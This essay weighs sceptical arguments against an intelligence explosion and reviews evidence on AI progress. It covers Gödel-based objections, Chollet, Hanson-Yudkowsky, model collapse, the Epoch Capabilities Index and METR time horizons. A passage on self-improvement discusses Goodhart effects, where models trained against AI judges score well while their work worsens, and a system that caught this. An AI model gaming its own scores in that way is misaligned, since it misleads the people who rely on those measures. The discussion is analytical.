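The British philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are essentially different from machines. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies from the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument. Lucas reasoned that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is some formula that the machine cannot prove but people can see to be true. Chalmers replied that this would at most rule out ordinary computing machines. The physicist Roger Penrose, who holds a view like Lucas's,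 thinks the brain relies on special quantum processes, but engineers could in principle build something that uses them too. Nobody has shown, either, that a person needs to recognise Gödel's formulas to design a computer.

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that engineers would need a mathematical model of the brain to build a machine that does what the brain does, and that nobody can build a complete one because the brain is a complex system. They conclude that general intelligence in a machine is mathematically impossible, not just beyond present technology.

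They give two good examples of the difficulty. Even the most primitive organism involves interactions between more than 100,000 biomolecules. In conversation, how long to pause depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, the emotions and social standing of the people there, and whether somebody has just looked at a phone.

But people have no complete model of conversation either, and they often misjudge a pause. A machine has to converse at least as well as a person, which is a much lower standard than having a complete model. It doesn't have to work the same way a person does. Aircraft fly without copying birds, and AlphaGo Zero reached its level of play without a model of a human player.

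Landgrebe and Smith accept that programs can imitate some parts or aspects of a complex system, so Good's conclusion depends on whether AI research is one of those parts. Much of the research consists of writing code and checking whether a score has gone up, which is more like chess than a memorial dinner. Deciding which problems are worth a year's work may be more like the dinner.

### Deutsch and the missing theory

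The physicist David Deutsch believes that a computer could think. In his essay "Creative Blocks" (2012), he argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain, so some program must be able to do what people do. He thinks existing programs lack the ability to create new explanations, such as scientific theories. Nobody understands how people do this. Until a philosopher works it out, he argued, programmers will not know what to write, and better hardware will not help them.

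Deutsch's objection applies to existing programs rather than to computers themselves. If he is right, it is hard to predict when machines will become intelligent, because the missing idea could come next year or in a thousand years, perhaps with no visible progress beforehand.

He would not expect an explosion even then. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he saw no reason to single out AI because "we already have billions of humans". The paper replies that digital minds have advantages that people lack, such as speed and ease of copying. Solomonoff's equations show why this matters, because in his model each new machine researcher makes the next one cheaper, which ordinary population growth does not do.

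Explanatory creativity is the candidate for X with the most support from current evidence. Toby Ord complained that AI systems prove theorems but hardly ever ask powerful questions. Patel accepted this complaint, which is close to Deutsch's view. It is less clear that AI research depends on this ability, since Sholto Douglas says the transformer combined ideas that researchers already had. But the fastest forecasts rely on a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, and that may well require a new explanation of how learning works.

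Other sceptics have mistaken the limits of one kind of program for the limits of computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Most AI programs at the time followed explicit rules. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, later suggested that the title should have referred only to rule-based systems without learning.

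Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, but not machine intelligence itself. He favours networks that learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would require a different method, though language models might still help researchers find it sooner.

### Bundy, Kelly and the many kinds of intelligence

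In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that machines lacked generality. He reviewed the most famous systems of the previous decades. Deep Blue could play chess but could not physically move the pieces. Boss, the car that won a 2007 contest for self-driving vehicles, could only drive. Watson won a television quiz and AlphaGo won at Go, but neither could do what the other did. Bundy did not think general AI was impossible in principle, but he had seen too many cycles of hype to expect it soon. He worried more that people would see a machine excel in its narrow field and trust it with tasks it could not do.

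The programs of one period may be narrow, but later programs can be broader. A single language model of 2026 can write code, translate a letter and explain a tax form, although it is much more reliable at some tasks than at others. Bundy expected the areas in which machines succeed to widen gradually, although he is usually grouped with people who deny such a trend. He also expected that machines would always have areas of stupidity.

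An explosion may not need a general machine. Chalmers's narrower version of the argument needs only programming ability, and Patel's needs only skill at AI research. Bundy foresaw a "zoo" of specialised machines, with people coordinating them and stepping in whenever one met a problem it couldn't handle. If one of those machines is good at building AI systems, it could start a loop of self-improvement, though the human coordinators might slow it down.

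In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly agrees with Bundy that intelligence is not a single scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who draws a line from mouse to genius and extends it upwards. But Good's definition avoids it by requiring a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and therefore on every scale.

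Kelly argues that no such machine can exist, because engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist machine. That is reasonable for machines of the same size and cost. But a large data centre uses millions of times as much power as a human brain, so it could be worse than a specialist machine at every task and still be better than a person.

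Kelly also found "zero evidence" that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. He wrote that only the resources going into it were growing that way. Kurzweil told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so ability rises one level at a time. The other experts he asked said they had no measure of intelligence, but without one, nobody could have shown that growth was slower than exponential either. METR's time horizon did not exist when Kelly wrote. Models have since doubled several times on that scale, but task length is only one of the many dimensions he had in mind.

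Kelly expected a great variety of new minds, which he compared to the Cambrian explosion of animal species rather than to a nuclear explosion. One of the roughly two dozen kinds he listed is Good's machine, a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn. Kelly doubted that it could keep improving mainly because no physical quantity is infinite, but an explosion could stop well short of infinity and still produce machines far more intelligent than people.

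### Floridi and agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, explains how machines could succeed at more tasks without becoming more intelligent. In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, he replied to Searle's review of his book *The 4th Revolution*. He wrote that ordinary technologies outperform people in ever more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". They can do this largely because people have made the world easier for them to operate in. He has since described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act and get results without understanding anything.

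A dishwasher illustrates this. A robot that washed up as people do would have to recognise a greasy pan, pick it up and judge when it was clean. Engineers avoided these problems by putting spray arms in a sealed box, which a person loads with plates made to survive the heat. Similarly, shops print barcodes on their goods so that a scanner doesn't have to recognise a tin of beans. As more work and shopping moves online, programs receive more of their input in a form they can already process. Floridi's example is apps that track their users' location.

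The essay *dumbing down* is gloomier, arguing that people adapt themselves as well as their surroundings to machines. They choose from preset options, talk in emojis and present themselves through status updates. The author denies that machines are becoming more intelligent and thinks society is making itself stupider to suit them.

Floridi's account seriously challenges some of the evidence for rising machine intelligence. Suppose a delivery robot completes 60% of its trips. The city then lowers its kerbs and paints guide lines on the pavements, and the robot completes 95% with the same software. Its success rate has risen just as it could have if the robot had become smarter. So figures for how many firms use AI, or how many tasks they give it, can't show that machines have become more intelligent.

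To separate the two explanations, a tester has to keep the task the same and change only the machine. Nobody changed the rules of chess to suit computers, but the ratings of chess programs rose for more than thirty years. The International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't set its problems to suit them either. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 got most four-digit additions wrong, and by 2025 language models had won a gold medal at the Olympiad. A friendlier environment doesn't explain these gains. Floridi could answer that games and examinations are already tidy environments, unlike the rest of the world.

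However, a tidy environment may be enough for an intelligence explosion. People designed programming languages for computers, and an AI company already keeps its code, experimental results and scores in digital form. If machines succeed wherever their surroundings suit them, AI research should be one of the first places they succeed, and the software loop could run without any machine having to work in an untidy physical environment. Floridi's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that the two hardware loops would follow quickly, since they also depend on mines, power lines and building sites.

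He also disagreed with Searle about what depends on the observer. He wrote that whether something counts as food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but that this does not make food a matter of opinion, because sand is never food. Searle replied that information always depends on conscious minds. If machine intelligence is like food, it depends on the task and the surroundings but is not just a matter of opinion, because no one can make a machine win at chess just by interpreting it differently.

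### From "no trend" to "no explosion"

Even if one of these writers has found a quality that computers lack, the last step of the argument can still fail. Step 4 is about X, but an explosion is a rise in the ability to design machines, so step 5 follows only if design requires X. Most of the writers who propose an X do not try to show that it does.

Even if design does require X and computers have made no progress towards it, Good's argument could still hold, because it is about what happens after a machine becomes better than people at design. It does not imply that anyone will see a gradual version of the explosion beforehand. The chip-maker T. J. Rodgers would have taken the lack of progress as decisive. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him comparing the singularity to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now".

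Turing used a nuclear pile to make this point about thresholds long before Yudkowsky. He suggested that an idea put into most human minds leads on average to less than one further idea, just as a neutron in a pile that is too small leads on average to less than one further neutron. He added that a few minds respond with a whole theory, and asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. In a pile where each neutron leads to k others, one neutron from outside produces 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Someone watching only for an explosion would have seen nothing in any of these cases, even when k was 0.99, just below the threshold of 1.

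Turing also distrusted conclusions about what machines can never do when people based them on the machines they had seen. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

A lack of progress would still be evidence against the first step of Good's argument, that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, and a good reason to expect a long wait. It would be a weaker reason if Deutsch is right, because one discovery in philosophy could then end the wait without warning. So a sceptic who sees no progress can reasonably say that an explosion isn't close, but not that it will never happen.

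As Fermi's team added layers of graphite and uranium to their pile, they measured how strongly it multiplied neutrons, so they could predict in advance which layer would make it critical. The corresponding measurement for AI is how much each generation of machines contributes to building the next. That contribution could rise towards the threshold for an intelligence explosion even if Searle is right that the machines understand nothing.

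## The case that machines improve without an explosion

Many sceptics expect machines to keep improving. They reject only Good's unstated assumption that the improvements will keep compounding. Unlike Searle, they make claims about rates of growth, so measurements could prove them wrong. Even if they are right, steady improvement could still be enough for machines to overtake people at one job after another.

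### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He pointed out that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak, and that people with exceptional IQs rarely have equally exceptional achievements. He concluded that improving an AI's software alone could not make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more.

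Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected that Chollet's reasoning would also show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who depend on their surroundings too. He also thought human geniuses tell us little about the limits of machines, because Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and a machine's hardware might be.

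Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a coin. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This is 1/2 before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. But its predictions soon approach the true bias of any biased coin, which makes it more general than a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%. The real world is full of regularities, so a method can be general in a useful sense without working on every imaginable problem.

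This answers the theorem, but not Chollet's better point that a mind needs experience, which takes time to collect. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot, and cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players in three days. However, AlphaGo Zero could play as fast as its chips allowed. An AI that has to wait for a clinical trial or a large training run can't gain experience faster in the same way.

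Chollet also argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. Only a civilisation can, and he thought a future AI would be in the same position as any one of us. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online and were led by four chess masters. Groups of people combine their intelligence badly, so a machine may not need nearly the total brainpower of a research community to outperform it. This partly answers the objection that Good compared a machine with only one person at a time. But it is a single game, and people can divide up the design of a chip much more easily than the choice of a chess move.

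Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because experiments would still take time. If computers became a thousand times faster instead, he guessed that progress would speed up at most fivefold. Since Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist, much of the dispute is about their size.

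### Linear science on growing resources

Chollet (2012) made an earlier, more mathematical argument in *The Singularity is not coming*, claiming that science progresses linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists rose about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thought physics might have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He explained this by arguing that the first researchers in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy.

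Chollet illustrated this by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty between 0 and 100. Each researcher in turn had 100 units of effort and chose the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total importance that this effort allowed. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 units of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that a field needs exponentially growing effort to keep progressing at a constant speed.

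Chollet's own figures don't show an exponential decline, in which each contribution would shrink by the same factor. The first drop is 61% and the second only 21%. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. As long as that pattern lasts, a field that doubles its total effort every ten years will double its total progress every twenty, which is slower but still exponential growth. The discoveries eventually run out because Chollet assumed a fixed number of them. He also acknowledged that he had no data on how importance and difficulty vary in real science.

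He then applied the idea to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is less important than the last by a constant factor. The sum of such a series is finite, so the AI's speed approaches a ceiling, and progress fades as its discoveries keep shrinking. This conclusion follows from the assumption of shrinking gains, which is also the assumption in Chalmers's example, where gains halve each time. Chollet noted that progress might still be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

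The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet, on the blog Windows on Theory, that individual intelligence rarely changes history by itself. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. He also thought that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

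Yudkowsky replied that the growth of the world economy refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. He broadly agreed that scientific progress had recently been linear, but blamed this on bureaucracy. Economic output could grow exponentially while scientific insight grows linearly. We can't infer directly from either how quickly AI researchers could improve AI with much more help.

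In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is a better argument than the simulation because it doesn't depend on a way of measuring science. It leaves open how far a system could improve before it reached the next bottleneck.

### Chiang's request for an example

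The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that anything has ever improved itself in the way the argument requires. No person is known to have repeatedly raised their own intelligence, and neither is any program. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, summarises Chiang's 2021 article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", in which he found the idea of an explosion less plausible the more he examined its assumptions.

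Compilers, which Chiang discusses, come closest to software that improves itself. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. If it is good at producing fast programs, it can translate its own source code into a faster version of itself. But doing this again gives the same program, because the faster compiler still uses the same methods to speed up code.

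de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees with Chiang that recursive self-improvement happens in a whole civilisation rather than in individuals, but adds that computers will fail to make themselves smarter only if people leave them to their own devices. People do not. An AI company combines models with staff, chips and data, and it has already produced a long series of better models. Chiang's challenge is therefore strong against the picture of one machine rewriting itself, and much weaker against a company that uses each model to help build the next. Nobody has yet shown that such a series would continue without the staff.

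### What a straight line of chess ratings shows

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, drew a sceptical conclusion from the chess ratings in the CITP post. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, but the ratings rose in a straight line. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it would have grown roughly like T log T, so waiting twice as long would give only a little more than twice the intelligence. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible, though he said nobody could be sure, and he put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion.

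His argument depends on treating Elo points as the right measure of a machine's output. But equal steps on the Elo scale multiply a player's odds of winning by an equal factor. If a machine's speed of improvement depends on its odds against a fixed opponent instead of its points, the result depends on how many points the machine gains each time its intelligence doubles.

| Points gained per doubling | Odds are multiplied by | How intelligence grows |
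|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 1.4 | With the square of time |
| 120 | about 2 | Exponentially |
| 240 | about 4 | Singularly, reaching infinity at a finite date |

In all three cases, Elo ratings would rise in a straight line if the input grew exponentially. The line therefore shows that chess programs improved steadily, but it doesn't show whether a feedback loop with the same returns would be weak or strong. Finding that out would require measuring how much sooner a better designer finishes the next design.

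### Thorstad on extraordinary growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He questions only how fast intelligence would then grow. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In Nick Bostrom's model, it doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers the claim that intelligence will grow this fast extraordinary, meaning very improbable before we look at the evidence, so a few suggestive arguments are not enough to make it credible.

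He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of hyperbolic, or singular, population growth. If the trend had continued, the world would have had infinitely many people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

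Growth that starts fast and then levels off follows an S-curve. Its simplest equation is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is the ceiling. A quantity at 1% of the ceiling grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate. An S-curve is therefore hard to distinguish from exponential growth using early measurements. For the same reason, we can't use those measurements to locate the ceiling, which might be a thousand times above human ability. Yudkowsky made this point in the MIRI reply to Chollet by noting that a supernova's heat is finite but would still kill anyone nearby.

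Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are warier and live in deeper water. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Approvals also depend on the cost of trials and on what regulators require, so these figures overstate how much harder ideas have become to find. Thorstad finds a similar decline in research on computer chips, which is more closely related to machine intelligence.

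Growth can continue as problems get harder, because the number of researchers can rise too. Chip-makers kept improving their products for decades by spending far more on research. In the software loop, better AI would supply the extra research labour. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for the kind of sustained growth Bostrom described, but it has less force against a more modest forecast, such as a burst of progress that multiplies AI's abilities by ten and then stops.

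### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion. Hanson mainly doubts that an explosion would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of a local explosion, in which a small team with an AI system and tiny resources finds one big innovation in software and takes off from there.

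Hanson expects progress to come from many small innovations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that most of the value in tools comes from specific tools, and that the same is probably true of intelligence. If so, a single project is unlikely to find all the innovations it needs, and improvements will spread through the economy as firms buy and copy one another's work. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the chance of one catastrophic version of the local scenario at much less than 1%. He argued that few technologies are very large leaps, few improve abilities across the board, and few powerful ones are kept secret by one project for long, so a technology with all three features must be rarer still.

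In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that everything speeds up when an innovation changes the process that produces innovations, as sex changed natural selection and science changed human inquiry. Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, compared this claim with the periods when human growth accelerated, which he identified with farming and industry. Few people in early farming societies could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Hanson thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He suspected that industry depended more on networks of specialists than on a scientific way of thinking. He asked why we should expect a change to the process of innovation to cause the next acceleration if such changes did not cause the past ones.

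Yudkowsky answered that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how quickly better designs appear. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It replaces the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the land supports fewer wolves. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky could hardly be confident in abstractions he couldn't connect to the historical record. This reply is hard to answer, because although the wolf example shows that Hanson's growth figures don't refute Yudkowsky's theory, it also means that Yudkowsky can't use such figures to support it.

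Later developments have partly supported each of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which is what Hanson would expect. But nearly all leading language models use a single design, the transformer, and one model can do a wide range of jobs, which fits badly with Hanson's emphasis on specific tools. He also thought that the first human-level AIs would be simulations of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain simulation. It adds that the researcher Paul Christiano has taken over as the main defender of gradual change.

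Gradual improvement could still be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast, based on past accelerations, that the economy will shift to much faster growth over roughly a decade. It objects that he gives no clear reason why the pattern should continue. The objection is fair, since Hanson is extrapolating from very few transitions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a longer delay. They argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that an invention changes the world only as fast as people turn it into products, test them in real conditions and reorganise their work around them. In medicine and transport, testing is slow because mistakes can kill. Felten made a similar point about computing power, which had grown by a factor of ten billion without a proportional increase in people's happiness.

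AI companies avoid much of this delay when they use their own models for research. They don't need a hospital's approval to let a model write training code, and they can stop using it the same day if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a much stronger case against a sudden transformation of the economy than against a sudden improvement in AI research.

### Why self-training degrades, and how outside checks help

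Some sceptics argue that a system that learns only from itself will get worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, collects the evidence. In one of those papers, published in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of their data and then degenerate, a process researchers call model collapse.

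To see why this happens, suppose a model uses a rare word once in every hundred words, and the next model learns from a 100-word sample of the first one's writing. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't, the next model will never use the word, and neither will any later model that learns only from its predecessor. Other samples contain the word two or three times, so its average frequency doesn't fall. But only a frequency of zero is permanent, so over many generations rare words disappear one by one. The same can happen to rare facts in real training sets, because although the sets are far larger, some of the facts in them are far rarer than the word in this example.

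Zenil gives a general version of the result, in which a system decays if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. A system can also reinforce its own mistakes. If a developer rewards a model for answers it is confident about, training strengthens the errors it is most sure of.

An outside check changes the result because it adds information the model did not have. Suppose a model solves a fifth of a set of problems. If its developer trains the next model on all the answers, four-fifths of the training examples will be wrong, but a proof checker can remove those first and leave only correct ones. The first model wrote the correct answers but couldn't reliably pick them out. AlphaGo Zero could likewise learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who won.

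The check has to be very reliable when the problems are hard. Suppose a test suite, which runs a program on sample cases, passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model solves 20% of the problems, 83% of the answers that pass are right, but if it solves only 1%, that falls to 17%. Experiments are also an outside check, but they are often slow and expensive.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this account. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single check against an outside source in the third round was enough to raise the amount of new information again.

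Across the papers in the survey, the most successful self-improvement usually depends on the most reliable checks, although Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern rather than a law. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by running code, then AI judges, and then a model's own confidence. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and keeps the ones that score best in automatic tests, found faster code for some calculations used in AI and better ways to schedule work in data centres.

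Choosing what to research is much harder to check. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from training on problems with checkable answers, and don't show that models are getting better at the other skills they would need to improve themselves. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. AI judges have this problem, because training a model hard enough to score well with one eventually makes the model's work worse.

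In at least one encouraging exception, A-Evolve-Training, an automated system for developing models, detected that its internal score was rising while results on an outside test were not. It then began to treat a high internal score as a warning. People had still chosen the goal and the outside test.

Chen and colleagues accept that fully closed loops degrade, but point out that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody knows how little outside information would be enough to keep a system improving. Chen and colleagues add that these results don't limit what AI could achieve with outside checks and people choosing the direction, which is how AI companies work today. Model collapse is therefore a good argument against a machine that improves in isolation, but it hardly affects the argument about companies.

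### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi argues that sixty years of research have produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He writes that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles, and that people devised every major advance in AI model design from 2023 to 2025. He adds that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

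Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top. El Louadi's chart of smooth progress is also weak evidence that nothing has accelerated, because he calculated its main line from the growth in computing power, using a formula in which performance improves smoothly with computing power. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, the line would not have shown it.

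The long absence of an explosion is also weak evidence against Good's argument, since Good expected one only after machines had surpassed people at design. El Louadi's claim that models contributed nothing to the design of AI is more relevant, but later evidence counts against it. Chen and colleagues describe POISE, which discovers new algorithms for training language models. A year after El Louadi's paper, METR attributed most of the acceleration it had estimated at Anthropic to help from AI.

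## Whether machine intelligence has been rising

The experts Kevin Kelly consulted in 2017 had no measure of machine intelligence, but researchers have since built several. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon track performance, and François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a machine learns something new. Scores on all three have risen steeply. A sceptic who still sees no trend has to show that the scores are misleading or that the tests don't measure what matters.

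### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. No single benchmark can show a long trend, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

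Epoch borrowed the method from the statistics of school examinations. It assumes that every model has a single ability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is larger if the benchmark separates strong models sharply from weak ones. The expected score is then:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch's software searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Because each model shares some benchmarks with others, the index can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 even if they share almost no tests, much as Elo ratings compare chess players from different decades. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

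On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), an early "reasoning model" that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scores 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra" gives that model 167. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Because the ECI is a single number, a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at programming can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. Most of the benchmarks also consist of problems with a definite answer, so we can learn little from the index about work that people would have to judge.

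### How long a task a model can complete

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cyber security, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. A task's length is the average time (strictly, the geometric mean) taken by the people who succeeded. Each model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

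The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. An early estimate put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

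Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the main figures in METR's series. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 could do tasks of 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes, GPT-5 three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, 12 hours. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length.

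In November 2026 METR published results from a collection with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. For tasks this long, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would need, so the newest figures are less certain than the early ones.

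Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that success half the time is a low bar, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he asks for results at 95% or 99%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. On the kind of curve METR uses, these figures imply that doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by a third. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model's horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, and METR thinks that would require many more short tasks.

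However, under a stricter standard, the task lengths are shorter at every point but still rise over time. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and the 80% horizon has risen from a few seconds in 2020 to about four hours. Marcus is right that these models are unreliable, but the tasks they can do reliably have been getting longer.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. A similar answer applies to much of this. If those people were all three times slower than a typical expert, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection weakens the evidence for the trend only if the error grows with the length of the task, which it might, because METR timed fewer people on the long tasks.

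### "Accelerating" on which scale?

Both measures cover the same models over the same months, but their curves have different shapes.

| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 40 hours |

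Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by 17 points, or 11%, while the time horizon became about 13 times as long. The same progress therefore looks like a fairly straight line when plotted in points and a steeply rising curve when plotted in hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converts between the two by equating about five ECI points with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

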